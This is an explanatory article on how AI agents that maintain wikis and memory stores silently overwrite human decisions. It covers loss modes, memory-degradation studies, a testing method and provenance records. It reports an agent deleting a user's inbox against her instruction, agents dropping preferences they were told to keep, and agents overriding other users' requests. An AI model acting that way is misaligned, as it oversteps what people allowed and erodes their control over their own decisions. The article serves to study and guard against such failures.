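# Protecting human decisions in knowledge that AI agents maintain

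## How an agent comes to overwrite a human decision

An agent-maintained knowledge base is a store of notes, pages or records that an AI agent writes, reorganises and corrects over many sessions. The agent is a large language model (LLM) with tools for opening files, running searches and writing to disk. People use these stores as project wikis, data catalogues and long-term memory for the agent, since an LLM on its own retains nothing between sessions. Many entries hold information the agent extracted from documents. Others record a human decision, meaning a choice, correction or approval by an identifiable person. The agent edits all entries with the same tools, sometimes on a schedule with nobody present. A silent overwrite is an automated edit that changes or removes a human decision without telling anyone.

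### The LLM wiki pattern

Many of these systems follow a design that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published on 4 April 2026 in *LLM Wiki*, a note for readers to paste into their own agents. He criticizes retrieval-augmented generation, the usual way to let a model answer from a collection of documents, because it saves nothing between questions. The system searches the collection for each question and gives the model the matching passages, so a question that draws on five documents needs the same synthesis every time. In Karpathy's design, the model reads each document once, writes what it finds into linked Markdown files (plain text with light formatting), and answers later questions from those files.

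The design has three layers. The model reads the raw sources at the bottom, such as articles, reports and data files, but never changes them. The wiki above them contains an index, a chronological log, and pages on people, projects and concepts. Karpathy writes of the wiki, "The LLM owns this layer entirely." The third layer, the schema, is a file of instructions on page formats and procedures.

The model performs three operations. To *ingest* a source, it writes a summary page, revises related pages and logs the change. One source may affect 10 to 15 pages. To answer a *query*, it reads the relevant pages and can save a good answer as a new page. *Lint*, a programming term for automatically checking source code, here means periodically checking the pages for contradictions, missing links and claims that newer sources have superseded.

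Karpathy argues that people abandon wikis because the upkeep grows faster than the benefit, and that a model can do the upkeep with almost no human effort. Human review is optional in his design. He prefers to ingest sources one at a time and read the results, but he also allows for large batches with less supervision. He also allows for a business wiki built from Slack threads, meeting transcripts and customer calls, "possibly with humans in the loop". People make many business decisions in those threads and meetings.

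Many open-source versions followed. *Knowledge Compounding* (2026) reviewed their code and judged them to be personal-grade prototypes, but people still use the pattern for real work. Nous Research's Hermes agent comes with *Llm Wiki*, a set of instructions, already installed. In *Karpathy's LLM Wiki as Agent Memory* (2026), Angie Jones describes a wiki of speakers, sessions and trends that she uses as program chair of several conferences. Her agent merges, corrects and retires entries without her, following rules in her schema. The wiki studied in *Progressive Disclosure for LLM-Maintained Wiki Knowledge Bases* (2026) had 709 pages, including proposals and policies.

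People and agents can also share a knowledge base. *WikiKB*, a project of GitHub Next, the research group at the code-hosting company GitHub, builds one on the wiki that comes with every GitHub repository. People read the pages in a browser, agents search and extend them through a defined interface, and either can import files, web pages and GitHub issues with their comments.

A memory store is the set of files or database entries that an agent keeps between sessions, outside the model's weights. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a store that is a directory of text files. Several sessions can share it, and the agent may write to it unless the developer chooses read-only access. Human corrections end up there too. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* reports that agents at Netflix carry over corrections that a person made mid-conversation. Developers can also run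 a consolidation job, which Anthropic calls "dreaming", to rewrite stored notes into fewer, shorter or more general ones. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, the job reads a store together with up to 100 past session transcripts, then produces a new store that merges duplicates and replaces stale or contradicted entries with the latest value.

### Decisions and facts

Taking the latest value is a reasonable rule for facts but fails for decisions, as an invented example shows. In January 2026 the finance lead of a company decides that reported revenue excludes refunds. If customers buy goods for €100,000 in a month and return goods worth €8,000, the report shows €92,000. She also decides that the rule applies from January on and that earlier reports keep their figures. Her decision goes on the revenue page of the company's knowledge base. In May a nightly maintenance agent ingests an onboarding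 guide from the sales department, which defines revenue as the total of all invoices, with no deduction for refunds.

Suppose the guide also lists 46 sales staff, while the knowledge base lists 40. The agent should update that number, because the old figure came from a document and the guide is more recent. The revenue rule is different because the finance lead decided that revenue excludes refunds, and she had the authority to do so. The guide is no evidence that she was wrong. Sales may use another figure for commissions, the guide's author may not have known about the rule, or someone with the authority may have changed it since. Only in that last case does the company have a new rule, and it applies because of the new decision, not because of the guide's date. Evidence can give the finance lead a reason to reconsider, but it doesn't change the rule by itself.

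Data governance specialists have long used this idea, which they call decision rights. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (Akhtar and Freeman, 2026) cites a 2010 framework by Khatri and Brown, who divide the field into domains such as data quality and access and ask who has the right to decide in each.

Corrections are harder to classify as either factual claims or decisions. In an example from Akhtar and Freeman, a reviewer reclassifies a supplier's part number. Her correction is a claim about the world and can be false. But she has usually seen and rejected the evidence that the agent relied on, so when the agent rereads the same document and restores its first answer, it has no evidence that she lacked. Akhtar and Freeman warn that such a correction may stay in an email or a ticket that the agent can't read, in which case the agent repeats the mistake.

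The LLM wiki pattern makes no provision for the distinction. It treats raw sources as the truth and wiki pages as derived from them. The enterprise system in *From Prompts to Contracts* (2026) uses the wiki only as context and treats source-backed claims as authoritative, because compiling pages loses information. This is sound practice for facts, since anyone can rebuild a damaged page from its sources. But a decision that the finance lead typed onto the page, or told the agent in a chat, may have no source. Rebuilding the revenue page from the documents on file would then produce the sales department's definition. Nous Research instructs its agent to put corrections in the wiki pages, because the raw files must not change, but it also describes those pages as "agent-owned". Filing a signed memo among the raw sources would preserve the finance lead's words, but the memo would be one document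 among many, and older than the guide.

### Six ways to lose the decision

A maintenance agent can lose the refund rule by replacing it, summarising it away, merging it with a similar entry, deleting it as stale, writing over it from an old copy, or placing a contradictory entry beside it.

In a direct replacement, the agent reads the guide, finds the sentence about refunds and rewrites it. Nous Research tells its agent not to overwrite silently, but its update policy starts with a check of dates because "newer sources generally supersede older ones". The agent records both positions and flags them for the user only if it finds a genuine contradiction. Whether the finance lead hears of the change therefore depends on whether the model classes the guide as an update or a conflict. When a user is present, the agent first discusses what it has read, but it skips this step in scheduled runs.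 It lists the changed files at the end, but seeing the revenue page in that list doesn't tell the user that a rule on it has been reversed.

An agent can also replace text by accident. *Silent Corruption* (Bob, 2026), an autonomous agent's published account of its own error, describes a session in which the agent tried to add one test result to a file of project ideas. It wrote a new file with the result but without the existing text, deleting 248 lines and adding one. File-writing tools commonly replace the whole file, so an agent that carelessly treats updating a file as writing a new one deletes any text it does not copy.

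Summarizing can also drop part of a decision, in a way that is harder to notice. For example, an agent might shorten "Reported revenue excludes refunds from January 2026 on; earlier reports keep their figures" to "revenue is net of refunds". An agent that later compares 2025 with 2026 will then recalculate the 2025 figures, which the finance lead had ruled out. In a comment under Karpathy's note, a developer asked how anyone keeps "the original nuance" from being lost as the model repeatedly rewrites pages.

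In February 2026, an agent lost an instruction from Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, in a similar way. She had told it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to take no action until she told it to. Her inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, the automatic shortening of an agent's working context when it grows too long. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction", she wrote in a post that Simon Willison quotes on his weblog. The agent then deleted her inbox (Fortune, 2026), although the same workflow had run well for weeks on a small test inbox. Compaction works on a conversation and consolidation on stored notes, but the case is a close analogy because the summary kept the task and dropped the condition on it.

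Merging goes wrong when two entries look like duplicates but are not. The sales department might have an entry of its own, under which revenue for commissions counts every invoice in full. Both entries are short and define revenue, so a clean-up job could easily merge them. The merged entry would then either apply one of the rules to both purposes or state a compromise that nobody chose. Akhtar and Freeman give an example from building equipment, where the label DISCH may mean the discharge side of a mixing box on one air handler and a position after the coil on another, a difference that a single definition would hide.

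Settled decisions are the most likely to be removed as stale, because nobody edits a rule that is working. Nous Research has its agent report a page as stale when the page was last updated more than 90 days before the newest source on the same subject. New documents about revenue arrive all the time, so by May the finance lead's January entry counts as stale. This check only produces a report, but a separate rule has the agent move a page to an archive folder and remove it from the index once newer content has fully superseded it. The agent begins each session by reading the index, so an archived rule still exists but is unlikely to guide anyone's work.

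Outdated pages can cause harm, so agents have good reason to remove them. Amazon traced one incident on its shopping site to an engineer who followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Amazon was responding to the Financial Times, which had described a wider pattern of incidents in which AI-assisted changes were a factor. Even in Amazon's narrower account, an outdated page did harm. An agent that never removed anything would protect the refund rule, but it would also protect every obsolete page around it.

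An agent can overwrite a decision without disagreeing with it, by saving a page based on an old copy. Suppose the agent opens the revenue page at 2:00 a.m., the finance lead saves her rule there at 2:10, and the agent saves its own version, built from the 2:00 text, at 2:20. Her rule disappears without the agent ever having read it. *Beyond Memory* (Moreira and Sweet, 2026), which presents a wiki template for research teams with several AI agents, describes a related failure called "agent overwrite", in which one agent's writes invalidate another's. Anthropic offers an optional safeguard for memory stores. A program can submit a hash, a short fingerprint of the text it read, and the update fails if the stored text has changed since. Consolidation leaves more time for overwrites to happen, because a dreaming job works from a clone of the store for minutes or hours, and developers then switch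 their agents to the result. Any decision that a person enters in the original store during that time would presumably be missing from the new one unless someone copied it across.

Finally, the agent may leave the revenue page alone and create a second page from the guide. A comparison of the store before and after shows only added text, because the decision itself is unchanged. The next agent to prepare a report will use whichever page its search ranks first. A ban on deletion does not prevent this. Moreira and Sweet keep old claims in place by convention, so that later readers can see abandoned approaches as well as results. They contrast this with LLM Wiki v2, an extension that lets better-supported claims supersede stale ones. Keeping everything preserves the finance lead's words, but a reader who finds two definitions still needs to know which one is in force.

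### Why version history is not enough

The old text usually still exists somewhere. Karpathy notes that a wiki kept in Git, the standard version-control system for software, gets version history without extra work. GitHub Next also relies on Git, and Anthropic stores a version of a memory at every change. These histories let someone recover the old text after noticing the loss, but they don't alert anyone to it.

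Git still had the full text of Bob's lost file, and the repair took about ten minutes. But it began hours after the loss, and only because another program, which compares news items with the ideas on file, happened to report that it was tracking no ideas. The faulty change had passed every automatic check, and its commit message described it as an update. Bob proposes an alarm for any edit that removes more than half of a file. This alarm would have caught the faulty change, but it would miss a reversal of the refund rule, which takes only a few words and leaves the page as long and tidy as before.

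Besides its revision history, Wikipedia has many editors who watch pages and argue about changes. *Memory as Metabolism* (2026) proposes an automated knowledge store for a single user and lists faster consolidation as an advantage, because the store "does not wait for human editorial consensus". That may be acceptable for one person's notes, but in a company, skipping the wait removes the time in which the finance lead would have objected.

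Anthropic may also delete old versions of a memory after 30 days, though it always keeps the recent versions of a memory that has not been deleted. If an agent deletes the refund entry in May and the finance lead asks about it in August, the text may be gone unless someone exported it. If a version remains, she has to find the right one and write it back herself, since the service has no restore command. The sequence of past texts doesn't show which wording was hers. Akhtar and Freeman describe an engineer who investigates a faulty rule months later and cannot tell whether the classification behind it came from a model, a reviewer or a bulk import. By August, three monthly reports may also have gone out with refunds counted as revenue, and restoring the page would not correct them.

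## Measuring how much automatic maintenance loses

The refund rule may be one of several hundred decisions in the company's knowledge base. When the finance lead discovers in August that it is gone, she doesn't know how many others are missing. To find out, someone has to record which decisions the knowledge base contains, let the maintenance agent run, and check which ones remain. Researchers have made similar comparisons, mostly with notes that agents write about their own tasks. Their results show how fast repeated rewriting can damage stored knowledge, but they don't provide a loss rate for human decisions. A team can measure that rate on its own system by adding test decisions and counting how many remain after maintenance.

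### Repeated rewriting

In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to a model's notes as it keeps revising them. They used ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 19 of these puzzles with 100% accuracy without notes. The researchers then gave it the correct solutions to the same 19 puzzles, had it write general lessons from them, and tested it again with the lessons in its prompt.

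When the model updated its lessons after each puzzle, its accuracy fell to 52.6% by the tenth round, or 10 puzzles out of 19. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions in a single update, its accuracy stayed at 100%, even after 50 rounds of refreshing. The model had the same correct solutions in both conditions, so the difference must come from how it updated its notes. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the share of puzzles that the model fails. According to the body, 54% is roughly the share it still solves.)

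Nineteen puzzles are a small sample, so Zhang and colleagues ran the experiment ten times on 33 puzzles that the model could solve without notes. Without notes, it solved each puzzle in at least one run, and its average accuracy was 58.5%. With notes from one pass through the stream of updates, it failed on 11 of the puzzles in all ten runs, yet its average accuracy was still 55.1%. This means the notes had made it more reliable on the other 22, which it solved about 83% of the time. After ten passes, it could still solve 20 puzzles, but its average accuracy had dropped to 38.5%.

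Part of the early loss may be chance, since a puzzle that the model solved once in ten attempts could easily go unsolved in the next ten. This kind of chance can't explain the later fall from 55.1% to 38.5%, because the model had notes in both cases and only the number of updates differed.

The researchers saw similar declines on other tasks. In WebShop, a simulated online store, the agent's success rate was 0.64 with notes made from 8 examples but 0.20 with notes made from 128, the same as with no notes. Each of the seven published memory frameworks they tested also fell from its peak performance in at least one setting. Long prompts did not cause the declines, since padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) changed accuracy by less than 4 points.

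A maintenance agent usually has more freedom than the model in these experiments, since it can decide when to edit. The researchers therefore gave four models a general-purpose coding agent and full control over their notes, including the ability to delete them. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved.

| Model | Without memory | At its peak | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
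| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

All four improved and then declined by 10 to 22 points. Claude Sonnet 5 still finished 8 points above its starting level, so keeping notes was worthwhile for it. GPT-5.5 gained only 2 points at its peak and finished 10 points below its starting level.

Zhang and colleagues ran the same material through several versions of the update procedure to find which part lowers accuracy. Accuracy was 43.2% when the model could rewrite existing notes, 50.0% when it could only add notes, and 64.0% when it could add and delete but not rewrite. It was 70.0% when the model could only add notes and couldn't see the earlier ones while writing. Keeping the original records of each attempt, without summarizing them, gave 76.6%. Rewriting existing notes was the most damaging step, and the nightly agent does this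 when it tries to improve the wording of the revenue page.

Deletion helped in this experiment because it removed bad lessons. Removing one faulty procedure from the notes also raised the success rate in WebShop, because the procedure had kept the agent clicking to the next page of results when it should have bought something. But if an agent deletes the refund rule, its score may not drop, because the test may not include any questions about refunds. A company that wants to know whether its decisions survive has to count how many remain.

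The paper also describes how a rule can lose its conditions. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, some tasks are to pick up an object and put it somewhere, and others require cleaning the object first. As the model repeatedly summarized its lessons, those from one kind of task lost the conditions under which they applied and misled the model on the other. "From January 2026 on" is a condition of the same sort. The paper also compares separate notes for each task with a single store covering all the tasks so far, over a sequence of 15 science tasks. Overgeneralized notes accumulated about five times as fast in the single store, and worthless ones about twenty times as fast, according to an LLM that judged the entries.

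Agents that could choose between keeping original records and summarizing them mostly kept the records. They solved about twice as many puzzles as agents that had to summarize at every step. Agents that never summarized did just as well. Zhang and colleagues don't regard keeping the original records as a permanent solution, since the records grow without limit, and summaries sometimes worked better. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated phone and computer apps, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 74% with one kind of summarized notes and at most 70% with any selection of original records. Growth is less of a problem for records of human decisions, though. The original record of the refund rule is two sentences long, and a company could keep thousands of such records in less space than one set of meeting transcripts.

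### Errors in single updates

*TrustMem* (Yang, Paul and colleagues, 2026) judges each update to a store separately, because a final score doesn't show which update caused a wrong answer. The cause may be an omission made months earlier. An agent can also answer correctly while there are errors in parts of the store that the question didn't touch. The researchers, who work at Samsung and the University of Notre Dame, aim to train agents that make fewer errors when they edit a store.

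Their agent receives text in chunks. At each step it can write a new entry, revise an old one, prune one, or do nothing. Each update consists of the new chunk c<sub>t</sub>, the store before the update M<sub>t−1</sub>, the agent's edits a<sub>t</sub>, and the store afterwards M<sub>t</sub>. A second LLM, the verifier, scores each update between 0 and 1. To keep the task manageable, it receives only the chunk, the edits and the entries they involve.

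The verifier applies three criteria, illustrated here with the night when the agent reads the sales department's guide. *Coverage* means that the important information in the new text, such as the figure of 46 sales staff, has reached the store. *Preservation* means that the agent has not deleted or distorted valid earlier entries without justification. *Faithfulness* means that the guide or the earlier store supports every new or changed statement.

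During training, the agent proposes several sets of edits for the same chunk and store. The verifier scores each set, and the training method raises the probability of the best set relative to the worst if their scores differ enough. The researchers rank the sets because they trust the verifier more to compare them than to score each one accurately. The agent also earns rewards for correct answers to questions about the finished store, for valid editing commands, for specific content, and for brevity. The brevity reward is 1 minus the ratio of the final store's length to the length of all the text the agent has read.

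Yang and colleagues report 40.1% fewer omissions, 79.1% fewer corruptions and 50.0% fewer hallucinations, each compared with the best competing system for that type of error. In one example of corruption, an older system stored Voltaire as a 17th-century figure when the text had placed him in the 18th. These percentages are relative, so a 79.1% cut would leave about 2% of updates corrupted if the best competitor corrupted 10%, and about 0.2% if it corrupted 1%. Cuts of this size suggest that checking each update is worthwhile, but a company can't use them to predict how many of its own entries will survive.

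The three criteria also don't settle the case of the refund rule. If the agent replaces the rule with the guide's definition, coverage is good because the definition is now in the store, and faithfulness is good because the guide supports the new sentence. The result then depends on preservation, where the verifier has to decide whether the January rule is still *valid*. It can't learn from the guide, the edit or the old entry that the finance lead had the authority to set the rule and the guide's author did not, unless the old entry says so. The other rewards don't help much. If no question is about the rule, keeping it earns nothing for correct answers and makes the store longer.

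Existing benchmarks have a similar gap. The *TrustMem* paper uses HaluMem, which tests for hallucinations when an agent extracts a memory, updates it, and answers questions from it. The paper's method gained 12.14 points in extraction F1, a score that combines how many of the extracted items are right with how many of the right items the agent extracted. It also gained 6.5 points on MemoryAgentBench, which covers retrieving stored facts, learning a task from examples, and understanding long texts. Other benchmarks include questions on knowledge updates, where the correct answer is usually the most recent one. An agent that also favored the most recent information on the revenue page would replace the refund rule, so a high score on such questions is no evidence that decisions are safe, and may even suggest that they are at risk.

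### When consolidation repairs notes

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026), a research post from 6 November, reports both damage and repair. The damage occurred in a simulated company acquisition, where Claude agents built a wiki from a set of contracts and Claude then wrote a legal brief from the wiki. According to 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the post, several agents wrote to one shared table of contract terms at the same time and overwrote each other's work. The brief covered 41 of the 57 facts on the grading list, or 72%. The wiki may have contained some of the 16 facts missing from the brief.

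Anthropic then had Claude review the failures, propose new instructions for building the wiki, and rebuild it. In the new version, each contract had its own page, written by a single agent that quoted the terms word for word. The new brief covered more of the facts. The three changes were made together, so how much each one contributed is unknown, but each addresses a risk to the refund rule. Having a single writer prevents agents from saving over each other's text from an old copy, and exact quotation keeps the words "from January 2026 on" in the entry.

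The repair took place in the video game Pokémon Red, where the player has to cross a cave system called Mt. Moon from west to east. Near the entrance is a ledge from which the player can fall back onto the earlier route. Claude used a nearby building as a landmark but wrongly noted that it stood on the eastern side, so it believed it had already crossed. According to Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026), Claude fell from the ledge three times, walked back to the previous town and never reached the city beyond the mountain. Anthropic then ran a dreaming job on the same folder of notes. Claude compared the note with the session log and corrected the error. With the corrected note, it reached the city in slightly under 2,000 steps.

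Claude could correct the note because the log contained the correct information about the building. If the finance lead told an agent about the refund rule in a chat, a dreaming job with access to that chat could likewise restore the rule. But if she typed the rule straight onto the page, the job would have no log to consult, only her sentence and the sales department's guide. Checking the page against its sources would then make her sentence look wrong.

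Anthropic also found that a wiki can improve over many rounds of maintenance, which seems to conflict with the results on ARC-AGI. Claude Opus 5 agents built one from about 350,000 internal files of Stainless, a software company that Anthropic bought in May. On 25 test questions, answers from the wiki alone met 13% of the grading criteria after 2 sessions and 48% after 128. Claude met 53% with a search tool and no wiki, and 61% with both. The agents checked statements against the original files as they worked, and there were enough files to keep adding new material for a long time. GPT-5.4 repeatedly worked on the same few puzzles, and each set of lessons built on the last. These differences may explain why the results differed, though neither experiment isolates their effect.

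These results depend on the task and the instructions. In a series of database questions, the agent learned the correct answer after each question and could write a note for the next one. 박정환 (2026), in *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)*, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 earned an average reward of 0.838 with memory and 0.655 without. But 机器之心 reports that two earlier models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, lost most of the benefit of memory when Anthropic told them to record only their failures. An instruction to protect decisions could also have side effects, so a team that adds one should check that the agent still does its other work well.

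In the post's comparison, after about 10,000 steps of Pokémon, the older model Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files and won one badge, while Fable 5 had about ten files and four badges. Thomas, in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon*, cautions that these are single runs described by the manufacturer. The comparison does not show that fewer notes are always better, because more than a year of development separates the two models and the newer one might well have earned more badges with either set of notes.

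Dreaming costs money, so Anthropic can't have every note checked repeatedly. According to Qubit, Anthropic recommends more frequent checks for notes that go out of date easily or that the agent uses a lot. The agent reads the refund rule every time it prepares a report, so the rule would be checked more often than most notes. A careful check might catch an error in the rule, but each check is also another chance to rewrite it.

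### Losses of what people asked for

None of these results separates people's entries from the agent's. Zhang and colleagues counted puzzles that a model solved with its own lessons, Yang and colleagues counted errors in stored text of every kind, and Anthropic counted facts and grading criteria. Human decisions could fare better than the average entry if agents recognize them and leave them alone, or worse because a decision often has no source document and its exact conditions matter.

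Evidence about how agents handle people's instructions comes mainly from individual cases. The agent that deleted Summer Yue's inbox in February was OpenClaw, an open-source assistant. Nobody knows how often OpenClaw loses an instruction during compaction, because this case became known through one user's loss and there is no count of the sessions that went well. The case does show why tests need realistic amounts of data, since the problem had not appeared in Yue's small test inbox. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) reports the dating company Keeper's claim that agents dropped user preferences its machine-learning lead had told them to keep. Anthropic denies that its model sabotages code.

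Controlled experiments on how agents handle people's requests have begun, but they use live tasks rather than stored memory. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) simulates four settings in which several people share something, such as a computing budget or a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each person had their own agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode requests from other agents' users. A knowledge base that several departments' agents can edit has the same structure, so a test with only one agent may miss part of the problem.

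### Planting decisions and counting them

A team can measure the loss directly. The tester works in a copy of the knowledge base, because planted decisions in the real one could mislead colleagues. She writes, say, 100 decisions in the style of the existing ones and puts them on the pages where such entries normally go. She keeps a separate list, which the agent can't open, with the exact wording of each decision and a question whose answer depends on it. For the refund rule, she might ask what the report shows for February if sales were €100,000 and returns €8,000, where the correct answer is €92,000. A second question, about December 2025, would test whether the agent still leaves the earlier figures alone.

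The tester should expose the planted decisions to the same risks that make real ones disappear. Some need a date old enough for the agent to consider them stale, and some need a near-duplicate with a different purpose, like the sales department's definition for commissions. For others, she prepares a contradicting document that arrives during the test. She can save a few while the maintenance job is running, to see whether the agent overwrites them from an old copy. The rest should have none of these risks, so that she can estimate how much the agent loses in ordinary operation.

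She should also plant facts that the agent ought to change, such as the old figure of 40 sales staff, and decisions that their owner later reverses. Otherwise an agent that never edited anything would get a perfect score.

Then she runs the maintenance job for a fixed number of nights, with the same documents in the same order each time she repeats the test. The order and grouping of documents can have a large effect on the results. In ALFWorld, Zhang and colleagues found that notes from a stream of small updates scored 17 to 38 points lower than notes from a single update with the same examples. If the company's agent processes documents one by one, a test that delivers them all on the first night could make its losses look smaller than they are.

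At the end, the tester compares each planted decision with her list. For the refund rule, the possible results look like this:

| Result | What the tester finds |
|---|---|
| Intact | The rule, its start date and the exception for earlier reports are all there, perhaps in other words |
| Altered | The page says "revenue is net of refunds", with no start date and no exception |
| Deleted | The rule is gone, or exists only in an archive that the agent doesn't search |
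| Flagged | The finance lead received a notice that the guide contradicts her rule before any change took effect |

A flag can accompany any of the other three results. The agent may warn the finance lead and leave the page alone, or warn her and change the page before she answers. The tester should therefore record what happened to each decision and whether its owner heard about the conflict in time. Silent overwrites are decisions that were altered or deleted without anyone hearing about it.

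A program can find the entries whose wording is unchanged and count them as intact. A person has to read the others, because an agent can rephrase a rule without changing its meaning, or reverse it by changing one word. An LLM can sort these entries first, but it will miss some contradictions, so a person should also read a sample of the entries it marks as harmless.

The questions on the tester's list reveal a loss that the table leaves out. If the agent puts the sales department's definition on a second page, the finance lead's rule is intact, but the next report may still show €100,000. The tester gives the questions to a fresh agent that has access to the store but not to her list. If a decision's text survives but the fresh agent answers its question wrongly, the decision no longer has any effect, and she should count it separately.

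To measure a protective step, the tester runs the whole test twice from the same starting copy, once with the protection and once without. Anthropic's dreaming job suits this because it leaves the original store intact, according to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*. She can process the same store with and without a protective instruction, which she enters in an optional field that Anthropic documents as a way for developers to influence what the job merges or drops. To simulate the second night, she uses the new store as the input of the next job. Arize, which sells monitoring software for AI systems, describes OpenAI's version of dreaming as rewriting memory in place. With such a system, she would have to save a copy before every pass.

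In the run without protection, planted decisions should look exactly like the company's existing ones. If only the planted ones carry a label such as "decision by the finance lead", the agent may treat them with more care, which would lead the company to underestimate its losses. The protected run can use such labels if they are part of the protection.

### From nightly losses to losses over months

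Small nightly losses add up. If the agent loses a share *p* of the remaining decisions each night, and each decision faces the same risk every night regardless of what happened to the others, the share that survives *n* nights is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The table gives this share for three loss rates.

| Loss per night | Left after 30 nights | After 90 nights | After 365 nights |
|---|---|---|---|
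| 1% | 74% | 40% | 3% |
| 0.1% | 97% | 91% | 69% |
| 0.01% | 99.7% | 99.1% | 96% |

An agent that handles 99% of decisions correctly each night would lose more than half of them within three months. To keep 99% for a whole year, it could lose only about one decision in 36,000 per night. Yang and colleagues report a 79.1% reduction in corruption. If a new method cut a company's 1% nightly loss by the same proportion, about 83% of the decisions would survive 90 nights instead of 40%, though the company would still lose about one in six.

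The formula can also give the nightly loss from the share of decisions that survive. If 74 of 100 planted decisions are intact after 30 nights, the nightly loss is 1 minus the thirtieth root of 0.74, or about 1%.

In practice, some decisions are at greater risk than others. Suppose that 10 of the 100 conflict with documents that arrive constantly, that the agent loses 10% of these each night, and that the other 90 are safe. The average loss on the first night is 1%, as in the top row of the table, but after 90 nights about 90 decisions remain, because only the 10 vulnerable ones have gone. Losses can also speed up, as they might if the agent keeps rewriting its own summaries, or come all at once when it tidies up an entire section. Telling these patterns apart requires a test over many nights, with a count of the remaining decisions after each.

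A tester who finds all 100 decisions intact can say with 95% confidence only that the true loss rate is no higher than about 3%. An agent with a 3% chance of losing each decision would still keep all 100 about 5% of the time (0.97<sup>100</sup> is roughly 0.048). Statisticians call this estimate the rule of three, because the upper limit is close to 3 divided by the number of cases. If the test lasted one night, a nightly loss of 3% is still possible, and at that rate only about 6% of the decisions would be left after 90 nights.

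Longer tests narrow the range. With 100 decisions and 30 nights, the agent has 3,000 chances to lose one. If it loses none, the upper limit is about 0.1% per night, provided the risk is constant and the losses are independent. With 90 nights, the limit falls to about 0.03%. Planting more decisions also narrows the range and lets the tester include more kinds of entry, but someone has to write them and read the results.

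When the tester compares the two runs, only decisions that survive in exactly one of them are informative. Suppose five survive only with protection, and none survives only without it. If the protection had no effect, each of the five would have been equally likely to survive in either run, and all five would survive in the same run in 1 case out of 16. With six such decisions, the chance would be 1 in 32, which is below the usual threshold of 5%. This again assumes that the agent lost the decisions one at a time. If all six were on a page that it deleted in a single edit, they are closer to one observation than to six. An LLM can also make different edits when it runs twice on the same input, so the tester should repeat the run without protection at least once. If the two unprotected runs differ by six decisions, a difference of six between the protected and unprotected runs is little evidence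 that the protection helped.

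## Recording who decided what

The tester can count her planted decisions because she keeps a list of them, but the company has a list of its real decisions only if the knowledge base records which entries are decisions. When the maintenance agent opens the revenue page in May, the finance lead's ruling looks just like a sentence that an agent copied from a report. The agent lacks the entry's provenance, which is the record of where it came from, who or what wrote it, and who checked it.

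### The PROV standard

*PROV-DM* (2013), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, provides a general format for such records. It describes the history of a file, a web page or an idea in terms of entities, activities and agents. An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as one version of the revenue page. An *activity*, such as editing, happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An *agent* bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. It can be a person, an organization or running software, so the finance lead and the maintenance agent are both agents in this sense.

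Relations connect these objects. When the finance lead adds her rule in January, an editing activity *uses* the old version of the page and *generates* a new one, and the record *associates* that activity with her. When the maintenance agent edits the page in May, it *acts on behalf of* someone, perhaps the data team that scheduled it. W3C says that whoever delegated the work keeps some responsibility for it, but doesn't specify how much. In that case, the record would at least show that the agent was working for the data team and not for the finance lead.

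W3C notes that a car in Boston may be a different entity from the same car in Cambridge. Each version of the revenue page can likewise be treated as a separate entity, so that the finance lead's approval of the January version doesn't extend to the May version.

A new version can *derive* from earlier material by revising it or by quoting some or all of it. The standard doesn't assume that an activity's output derives from something just because the activity used it, since a painter may mix paint that never reaches the canvas. Similarly, the maintenance agent may open the sales guide and ten other files in one night. A list of those files doesn't show which one led it to change the refund rule, so the agent has to record that separately.

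The standard also lets a record have its own provenance, so a reader can find out who claimed that the finance lead approved the rule. It has no relation for approval, but a company can describe an approval as a review activity that used a particular version, with the finance lead in the role of verifier, and add its own attributes for the reason and scope.

### A record for the refund rule

The table shows a full record for the refund rule, with invented details.

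| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Wording | Reported revenue excludes refunds from January 2026 on; earlier reports keep their figures. |
| Author | User account 0417, finance lead at the time; decided the rule and typed the wording |
| Verifier | User account 0417 |
| Source | The author's own decision; no earlier document |
| Reason | The company's loan agreement defines revenue net of refunds |
| Scope | Monthly and annual revenue reports; not sales commissions |
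| Date | Decided and verified on 14 January 2026 |
| Review date | 14 January 2027 |
| Hash | SHA-256 code computed from the wording, scope and dates |

The source field lists the decision itself as the source, so a dreaming job shouldn't reject the rule for lack of a document. The scope separates the rule from the sales department's definition for commissions. The review date is a time for the finance lead to reconsider the rule, but the rule doesn't expire then.

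The reason lets an agent notice when circumstances have changed. If the bank rewrites the loan agreement, the agent can ask the finance lead whether the rule still stands. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) tested a similar idea by having agents record what each stored verdict rested on and consult those notes later. This was nearly as safe as rechecking everything, and in the main setting it took 37% fewer verification calls. The benefit depends on the writer recording the reasons, which busy people often don't do.

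The hash is a short code computed from the text, and it changes completely if a single character changes. Hashes from SHA-256, a common hash function, are usually written as 64 letters and digits. A program recomputes the hash whenever it displays the rule. If the result matches the stored hash, the program can show the rule as human-verified, meaning that a named person has checked its current wording, whoever wrote it. The hash has to cover the scope and dates too, because an agent that changed the scope to "all revenue figures" would alter the decision without editing the sentence.

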